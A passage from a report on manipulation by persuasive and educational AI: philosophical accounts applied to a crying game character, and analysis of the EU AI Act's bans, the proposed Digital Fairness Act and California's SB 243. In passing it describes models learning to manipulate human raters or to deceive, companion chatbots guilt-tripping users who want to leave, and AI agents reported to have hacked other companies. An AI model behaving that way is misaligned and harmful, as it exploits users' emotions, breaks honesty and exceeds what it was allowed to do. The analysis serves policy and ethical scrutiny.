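But pressure alone can't make influence manipulative. A teacher who deducts marks for late homework puts far more pressure on pupils than a cartoon does, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account counts pressure as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The late penalty applies to everyone. Tears work best on pupils who can't bear to upset anyone, but the game shows the same tears to all pupils, so it is unclear whether they are manipulative on Rudinow's account.

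In 2025 Noggle proposed a single account of trickery and pressure, in which both cause mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. On this account the molecule's tears may not count as pressure, because a pupil who already believes she ought to do the experiment acts on her better judgement when she returns to it.

### Indifference to reasons

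On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively if they want someone to do something and choose their method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons to do it. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* speaks of indifference instead, because "careless" misleadingly suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers.

To apply this account, one can ask whether the designers would have chosen the tears even if the tears showed the pupil no reason to study. They probably would have, since the program uses emotion to respond to a low score, so the tears are manipulation. A hint that the designers chose because it explains why the plant needs water would not be. (When Klenk puts the same question about a meditation app's notifications, the manuscript treats "no" as the incriminating answer, but the definition requires "yes".)

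One objection to Klenk's account is that it makes most advertising and a lot of parenting manipulative. Klenk accepts this, but replies that manipulation is not bad by definition. Parents often can't give small children reasons they would understand, and influencing them in other ways is often permissible. On this view, knowing that the tears are manipulative isn't enough to decide whether anyone should object to them. We also need a separate theory of when indifference to a person's reasons is wrong.

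### Is every peripheral cue manipulative?

If manipulation means bypassing reason, every peripheral cue may seem manipulative, including the picture of a cardiologist in a walking app.

A cue that works as a shortcut isn't necessarily manipulative, because shortcuts can be sensible. A thirteen-year-old can't check most claims about cell membranes, so she does well to believe a biologist, whose endorsement is good evidence even if she accepts it without much thought. Emotions can also fit the facts, as fear does when a photograph shows what smoking does to lungs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit is weak evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, but few people would call wearing it manipulation.

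The case against persuasion agents depends less on the cues than on how the agents choose them. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", caring whether a reason works and not whether it is good. A selection rule that learns only from people's responses chooses reasons in the same way. Kaptein and van Halteren's program sent the line "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads" to users on whom it seemed likely to work. The line may well have been true, but the program didn't check, and it would have sent a false line by the same rule if somebody had added one to the stock. The same sentence would have been ordinary advice from a human coach who believed it.

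Designers could reduce this problem by giving the program only cues that are true and relevant to the person, then letting it pick the most effective. On Noggle's account this would not be manipulation, because none of the cues would lead anyone astray. Klenk would probably accept it too, since the designers would have rejected any cue that revealed no reasons. But the way the program chose a cue for each person could still be a hidden influence, and Gorin's climate candidate shows that good arguments can serve a concealed plan, which checking the cues would not detect.

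Some cues are meant to make a person think more, and the molecule's tears might do so if they make the pupil feel needed. Even then, she has to decide both how to explain osmosis and whether to work on it now. The tears may lead her to think carefully about the explanation, but they influence her decision to work on it by making her feel bad.

A better cue would help with that decision too. The molecule could say, "Your map still has two gaps, and the lesson ends in ten minutes. Do you want to finish it or take a break?" This gives her relevant facts and a real choice, so it is hard to object to on any of these accounts unless the game has a hidden purpose.

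### Can software manipulate without intentions?

The molecule's tears can count as manipulation even for Noggle and for Susser and colleagues, who require intention. The molecule has no intentions of its own, so the relevant ones are those of the people who wrote the rules that make it cry.

Manipulation is harder to judge when software finds a cue that nobody planned. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of an interface and keeps whichever increases engagement. It might settle on a version that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen it. Philosophers could say that manipulation requires no intention, that this is not manipulation, or that software manipulates only in a looser sense. They could also blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent it.

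In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Roughly, a system has an incentive to influence people if changing them would help it achieve its objective. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what, and checking for a path from the system's action through the person to the reward. They point out that the incentive also depends on the system's power. A system will often have an incentive to influence people if it can do so easily, but has little to gain by trying if it barely affects them.

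*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition of intent that doesn't require a human-like mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. The paper also calls covertness a good but imperfect sign of manipulation, because relying on it sometimes backfires.

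These definitions separate systems that look similar to their users:

- The Persuasive Teachable Agent has no incentive of its own, because it follows a fixed map and receives no reward. Nor does it plan how its tears will affect the pupil.
- Duolingo's program has an incentive, because its reward depends on whether learners complete a lesson. It doesn't plan beyond the next reminder.
- The planning version of Sam, the quit-smoking coach, has an incentive and arguably intent as well, because it calculates how each message will change the person's later state and effort.

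Sam is trying to help people with a goal they already have, so intent in this thin sense can't make an influence wrong. Such intent shows where to look for manipulation, but someone still has to judge the goal and the method.

A program that displays a teacher's explanation gives the pupil reasons whether or not it understands them, and today's language models can compare and criticise reasons themselves. Klenk therefore went too far in once suggesting that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation because most of them can't understand causes, let alone reasons. In Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, Klenk more plausibly claims that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation by people who mean no harm. Another of Klenk's posts, Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, focuses on influence that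 is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. A guilt-inducing reminder a program keeps sending because it works fits that description. Its designers may not have intended the guilt, but they chose the reward and could have checked how the program was getting it.

### What changes the verdict

Even if the tears are manipulation, they may not be wrong overall. Philosophers call an act pro tanto wrong if there is a moral reason against it that stronger reasons can outweigh, as when someone manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Some manipulation, such as a feint in football or a tearful scene in a play, may not be wrong even in this sense. A game character's tears are similar to these cases, but people have usually chosen to play football or go to the theatre, whereas the pupil is playing VS Saga because it is her science lesson.

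Influencing a learner toward a goal they share is easier to justify, but it can still be manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into holding firm. He probably does the right thing, but helping her honestly would have been better. Renzo argues that manipulating people toward their own goals still fails to treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue those goals.

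On Gorin's more lenient view, manipulating the depressed patient is not even pro tanto wrong, because the patient is not responding well enough to reasons and the doctor is steering toward something the patient has good reason to do. A pupil who wants to pass biology may meet the second condition, but finding a rabbit more interesting than osmosis doesn't make her unable to respond to reasons.

Consent matters most when it comes before the influence. Many ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid, so a pupil who clicks "OK" because the molecule is crying has not agreed to the crying by doing so. Her consent would mean more if the game told her at the start that the molecule cries when she stops working, and let her turn the crying off. Even then, a pupil who has to play may not feel free to refuse.

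Disclosure rules out manipulation only on accounts that require manipulation to be hidden. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she sees them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Similarly, a pupil who knows about the motivation score may still feel guilty when the molecule cries.

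What a designer discloses also matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. The molecule openly asks for a lesson, so unlike Google DeepMind's chatbot, it does not hide its main objective.

Ease of refusal matters most on the pressure account. The game would put much less pressure on pupils if they could press "not now" and the molecule accepted it cheerfully.

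A crying puppet may be a reasonable way to get a three-year-old to brush their teeth, since explaining tooth decay would achieve little. But young children are also easier to exploit, because they may not realise that someone designed the puppet's tears to affect them. By thirteen, most pupils can understand why they need to finish a task, so there is less excuse for using tears instead of reasons.

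Teachers have authority to steer pupils in ways that strangers don't. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A teacher's role includes setting tasks and telling pupils to get back to work. That supports steering the pupil away from the rabbit, but a teacher who can simply say "back to the plant, please" has little need to use tears to make her feel guilty. Authority can also add to the pressure, as it does for the patient who doesn't want to upset the doctor. A school can lend its authority to a software company only for things that a teacher would be entitled to do.

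Defenders of paternalism can point to long-term benefits. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her more reflective. This may increase her autonomy (her ability to govern her own life) even if it interferes with one decision. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and fully autonomous, and that claims that technology reduces autonomy need empirical evidence. Nobody has tested whether the molecule's tears make pupils more or less able to direct their own learning. Even if the tears do no lasting harm, it would be better to give pupils an honest reason to go back to work than to make them feel unfounded guilt.

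### Three changes to the case

Each of the following changes alters one feature of the original case:

- The pupil knows the rule. The game shows her the motivation score and explains that the molecule cries when it is low.
- The cue fits her weak point. A persuasion profile has found that she can't bear to let anyone down, so the program uses tears on her and a neutral hint on her classmates. She doesn't know about the profile.
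- The goal is time in the game. The company earns money from every extra minute, and the molecule cries when she tries to leave after finishing the lesson. The designers know that staying won't help her, but she thinks it is still part of the lesson.

The table shows whether the tears are manipulation on each account. For subverting reason it uses Renzo's version, and for pressure it uses Rudinow's.

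| Account | Original case | She knows the rule | The cue fits her weak point | The goal is time in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subverting reason | Probably | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty mental state | Yes, if the aim is guilt | Yes, if the aim is guilt | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

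Fitting the tears to the learner's weak point makes them manipulation on every account, because it adds a hidden selection rule and exploits guilt that the designers know is disproportionate. Changing the goal has almost as large an effect, but it doesn't matter on the pressure account, which considers only how hard the molecule pushes. Explaining the selection rule to the learner makes surprisingly little difference. It clearly makes the tears less manipulative on the hidden-influence account, and it may do so on Renzo's if the learner comes to discount them.

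### Where the accounts agree and divide

On most of these accounts, an influence is manipulative when someone deliberately exploits a person's weakness, hides the purpose and gets the person to act on grounds the influencer knows are bad. There is also wide agreement that a good outcome doesn't prove the method was acceptable, and that manipulation is sometimes justified.

The accounts disagree about cases where only some of those features are present. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden, while Noggle and Klenk do not. Gorin thinks even sound arguments can be manipulative, but on Noggle's account an honest appeal to true and relevant facts is not. Philosophers also disagree about whether a selection rule can manipulate anyone if nobody intended it to be manipulative, and about whether manipulation is normally wrong.

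*An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter of Shlomo Cohen's book on manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture the concept. Cohen thinks influences can only resemble clear cases of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree. Barnhill suggests the more practical approach of identifying the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. In the molecule's case, the feature is guilt about an injury that never happened. Even without an agreed definition, the designers could replace that guilt with an honest reason for pupils to return to the lesson.

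## European law: banned manipulation and the education rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans manipulation by AI systems only when it causes significant harm or is likely to, and does not settle what counts as manipulation. The crying molecule is manipulative on several philosophical accounts, but it is almost certainly legal in Europe because going back to a science lesson does the pupil no serious harm. If the game had used AI to read boredom in her face, her school could not legally use the game, whether or not the molecule cried.

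Article 5 of the Act contains three bans that matter for persuasion agents: a manipulation ban (Article 5(1)(a)), a vulnerability ban (Article 5(1)(b)) and an emotion ban (Article 5(1)(f)). A company that breaks one of them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest official explanation of the bans. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission writes that regulators should read the bans narrowly, since violations carry the highest fines.

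### The manipulation ban

The ban covers both the companies that sell an AI system and the organisations that use it, but only if the system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
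- The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as by flashing an image too quickly for people to notice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. The Commission describes a manipulative technique as one that aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. One of the Commission's examples, a system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages for each individual, is close to a persuasion profile.

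The concept of material distortion comes from EU consumer law, where a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. For AI systems, the Commission recommends looking at the average member of the group the system targets. Because a language model may write a different message for every user, regulators can also consider how the system affects a particular person.

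The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. According to the guidelines, a companion app may break the ban if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. An app that has a human-like personality and keeps people engaged does not break the ban if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

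### Between persuasion and banned manipulation

The guidelines separate manipulation from what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but gives accurate information, is open about the system's objectives and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The Commission would also allow a language-learning program to use subliminal techniques if it told its users and they freely agreed.

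Many persuasion agents fall between lawful persuasion and banned manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot does not break the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, which seems inconsistent with its use of subliminal techniques. Sam, the quit-smoking coach, puts its appeals to experts in plain text, so it should be even less likely to break the ban.

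The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices say that manipulation can be banned even if neither the company nor the system intends harm. They give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users into exercising without rest or water. Good intentions do not excuse the company if a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the company has taken no suitable precautions. Privacy World's legal blog post *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) therefore goes too far in suggesting that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation that nobody intends to be harmful. But the post is right that a lot of well-meant manipulation remains legal because it is unlikely to do serious harm.

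### Manipulation that nobody programmed

The Commission says the manipulation ban can cover a system that discovers a manipulative technique by itself, even though the ban uses the word "purposefully". The ban can apply when a model learns to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings. It can also apply when a system learns to deceive because deception improves its performance.

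A companion app's maker therefore could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody wrote the line "Please don't leave". Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm. The guidelines do not specify how often a chatbot can plead with its users before this stops being incidental. A company that tests its chatbot's replies to goodbyes, finds the pleas and leaves them in would struggle to rely on this exception.

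The Commission's reading is sensible, since a technique that emerged in training harms users as much as one that developers designed. But the reading stretches the word "purposefully", and a court might not accept it if the court took the narrow approach recommended elsewhere in the guidelines.

A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may not count as using a deceptive technique if its maker has warned users and added safeguards. The Commission is stricter in sensitive settings such as health and education, which include most of the uses covered in this report.

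### The vulnerability ban

The vulnerability ban covers AI systems that exploit a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike the manipulation ban, it does not require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the people the ban protects may already have a limited ability to make one.

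Children under 18 count as vulnerable because of their age. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Another is a human-like system that simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission recommends extra caution when the harm to children is uncertain.

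The social category covers people in extreme poverty, for example, and can include people in temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. It does not include loneliness, which anyone can experience. A company that exploits lonely adults could still break the manipulation ban, but a regulator would have to show that the company impaired their ability to decide.

### Reading emotions in schools

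The emotion ban prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies whether or not the system is likely to cause harm. According to the guidelines, lawmakers seriously doubted the science of emotion recognition and were concerned about the power that schools and employers hold.

Under this narrow exception, a school could use emotion recognition to help an autistic pupil, but not to assess pupils' well-being, motivation or satisfaction with their lessons. It also may not use the technology to infer how interested or attentive pupils are.

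The guidelines restrict the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes faces, voices, posture, eye movements and the way someone types, but not the content of a text. The ban therefore covers a tutor that infers frustration from a pupil's voice in a school, but not one that infers it from the typed words "I hate this".

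Clicks are harder to classify. A pupil who picks "Ok. Probably later" from a menu is giving a reply, much like typing a line of text, and the choice is hardly biometric. The rhythm and speed of the pupil's mouse movements are closer to the Commission's example of typing, so a program that used them to detect boredom could fall under the ban, even in the same game.

The Commission limits the ban in Article 5(1)(f) to systems that use biometric data, although the article does not mention such data. It takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term that the ban does not use, and argues that the Act's rules on emotions should have a similar scope. If the Court of Justice rejected that argument, a tutor that scores motivation from clicks could become illegal in schools. Its designers could reply that motivation is not an emotion, but the Commission's guidelines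 treat it much like one.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act. The Act therefore allows a school's software to infer from a drooping face that a pupil is tired, but not that the pupil is bored, although the two may be hard to tell apart on camera.

### When a tutor is high-risk

The Act also lists uses that are legal but "high-risk". Point 3(b) of Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer the learning process in educational institutions. A maths tutor that marks an exercise and uses the result to pick the next one fits this description well. A general language-learning app for adults at home probably does not, unless its maker also intends it for schools.

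Recital 56 says that AI can help pupils, but that systems that evaluate them deserve strict treatment because they may determine the course of someone's education and career. A game about osmosis seems unlikely to do that, and Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. But a system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, as the European Commission notes in its examples for education. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's performance, interests or behaviour. A learner model attached to an identifiable pupil does this, so the feature that lets a tutor adapt may also disqualify it from the exemption.

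The maker of a high-risk tutor must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, provide clear instructions, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the system is. Stating the accuracy could be difficult for the maker of a tutor like the Persuasive Teachable Agent, whose designers never compared its motivation scores with an independent measure. The school must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee the system. Public schools may also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

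None of these rules requires a tutor to use arguments instead of guilt, but a maker that took the risk assessment seriously would have to consider how guilt might affect pupils.

These duties are not yet in force. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the resulting amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (FPF, 2026) gives the new date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these include education. The amendment left the three bans in place.

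| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, vulnerability and emotion bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement of those bans | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for education and emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

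Fadilpašić (2026) pointed out to small companies in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the delay does not cover the transparency rules for chatbots. Systems on the market before December 2027 can also get a grace period, so some tutors may escape the high-risk duties for longer. In May 2026 the Commission released *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which includes a section on evaluating learning outcomes.

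### Three systems under the Act

The table shows how these rules apply to a game character that infers low motivation from a pupil's clicks, a tutor that reads faces, and a companion that uses guilt to delay a child's goodbye.

| Rule | Game character | Face-reading tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation ban | Almost certainly not broken | Depends on what it does with the inference | Possibly broken |
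| Vulnerability ban | Almost certainly not broken | Depends on what it does with the inference | Possibly broken |
| Emotion ban | Probably not broken | Broken if a school uses it | Not broken at home |
| High-risk duties | Perhaps | Yes, where the system is legal | Not if it only reads text |

The game character may not be an AI system under the Act. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Persuasive Teachable Agent uses event rules, arrows and weights that its designers chose by hand. The designers could argue that its fuzzy cognitive map infers its outputs from expert knowledge, which the definition can include. A version that learned its weights from data would almost certainly qualify.

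If the character is an AI system, the manipulation and vulnerability bans would probably not apply, for lack of significant harm. Whether it is high-risk depends partly on how broadly regulators read "learning outcomes". A motivation score isn't a learning outcome, but the game also marks the pupil's concept map and has her try again when she gets it wrong.

The clearest case is the face-reading tutor, which a school can't use to infer interest or motivation, even if it responds kindly. A family that buys the same product independently can legally use it, but it counts as a high-risk system and its users must be told that it reads emotions. A school also can't get around the ban by requiring pupils to use an outside company's app. The Commission does not discuss a teacher who only recommends such an app for homework, but that would be hard to call a free choice if the rest of the class used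 it.

The companion case is the most uncertain. A plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" plausibly exploits a child's immaturity, but one plea that keeps the child chatting for another minute does not cause significant harm. If the companion pleads like this every night and the child loses sleep, withdraws from friends or becomes dependent on it, the case for a violation is strong. A regulator would need evidence that the pleas contributed to the harm. The goodbye experiments cannot provide that evidence because they tested adults in single conversations.

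The Commission writes that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities should apply when a system targets a vulnerable group, and the ban on manipulation when the exploitation works regardless of anyone's particular vulnerability. A company whose AI companion shows every user pleas to stay could argue that only the manipulation ban applies. The regulator would then have to show that the pleas impaired a child's ability to make an informed decision, although it could take the child's age into account.

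### Is the harm threshold too high?

The threshold's main weakness is that it can miss small, frequent harms. If a companion app delays 10 million people by one minute every night, they lose about 19 years in total each night, but no one person loses more than a minute.

The guidelines partly address this by letting regulators add up repeated effects on the same person. Short-lived effects count for more if they happen often, and psychological harm can build up slowly. But the Commission says the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so a tiny loss does not become a significant harm just because millions of people suffer it.

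The threshold also means that the law does not account for process harm, which comes from the method of influence rather than its results, as the example of subliminal messages against smoking shows. People who think manipulation is wrong in itself will find this unsatisfactory.

On the other hand, a ban without the threshold could catch much ordinary persuasion. Advertisements and charity appeals often exploit biases, and many good teachers use praise or suspense to hold a class's attention. If software did any of these things, its maker could face a fine of 7 percent of turnover even if it hurt nobody. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are also not harmful manipulation in themselves.

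That defence is somewhat overstated. Even without the harm threshold, a regulator would have to prove that a system used a forbidden technique, materially distorted a person's behaviour and impaired their decision. Most praise and advertising would not meet these conditions. But the conditions are vague, and companies would have to guess how a court would apply them. A high threshold is reasonable for the Act's most severe penalties, as long as another law deals with lesser manipulation.

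Consumer law can cover some manipulation that doesn't cause significant harm, because the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has no such threshold, according to the guidelines. The Commission's separate 2021 guidance on that directive treats continuing to use a service as a decision that a company can unfairly influence, so a guilt-inducing reply to a user's goodbye might already break consumer law.

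This protection is weaker in classrooms. Consumer law covers dealings between traders and consumers, but a pupil uses the tutor the school has assigned. If a school's tutor manipulates pupils without reading their faces or causing serious harm, neither set of rules clearly prohibits it.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone affected can complain to them. About a year after the bans began to apply, FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and none appears to have done so since. Responsibility is split among many authorities and psychological harm is difficult to prove, so the lack of cases doesn't mean that companies are complying.

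The first big test of the Act concerns hacking rather than manipulation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies. The AI Office also has a role in addressing manipulation. The Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission includes "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks covered by the new rules.

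The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, also prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and it requires the largest services to assess the risks their design creates. In August, the EU added ChatGPT to its list of services under closer scrutiny, according to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). A small companion app would not face the same duties.

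### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a law that could cover much of the manipulation that falls below the harm threshold. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The rule would not require significant harm and would apply whether or not the trader uses AI. The Commission could add new designs to a blacklist and, in some large cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

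The proposal also refers to consumers whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance. That might protect some severely lonely people, whom the AI Act's vulnerability ban leaves out.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but objects that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users (2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Her objection is especially strong for a child whose AI companion begs them to stay, because the child would have to find the switch and want to use it. Turning these features off by default would protect such a child better.

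It is unclear how well the proposal would handle software that acts or talks like a person. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, name AI agents among the subjects that need closer study. The proposal offers no protection yet, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not taken positions and the law would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

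### A different approach in California

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires specific safeguards without requiring a regulator to decide what counts as manipulation. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

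A missing reminder is much easier to prove than a distorted decision, and an injured user does not have to wait for a regulator to act. But the law does not prohibit the companion from making a child feel guilty about leaving, so a company could send the required reminder and still have its companion answer the child's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" Lawmakers also removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app.
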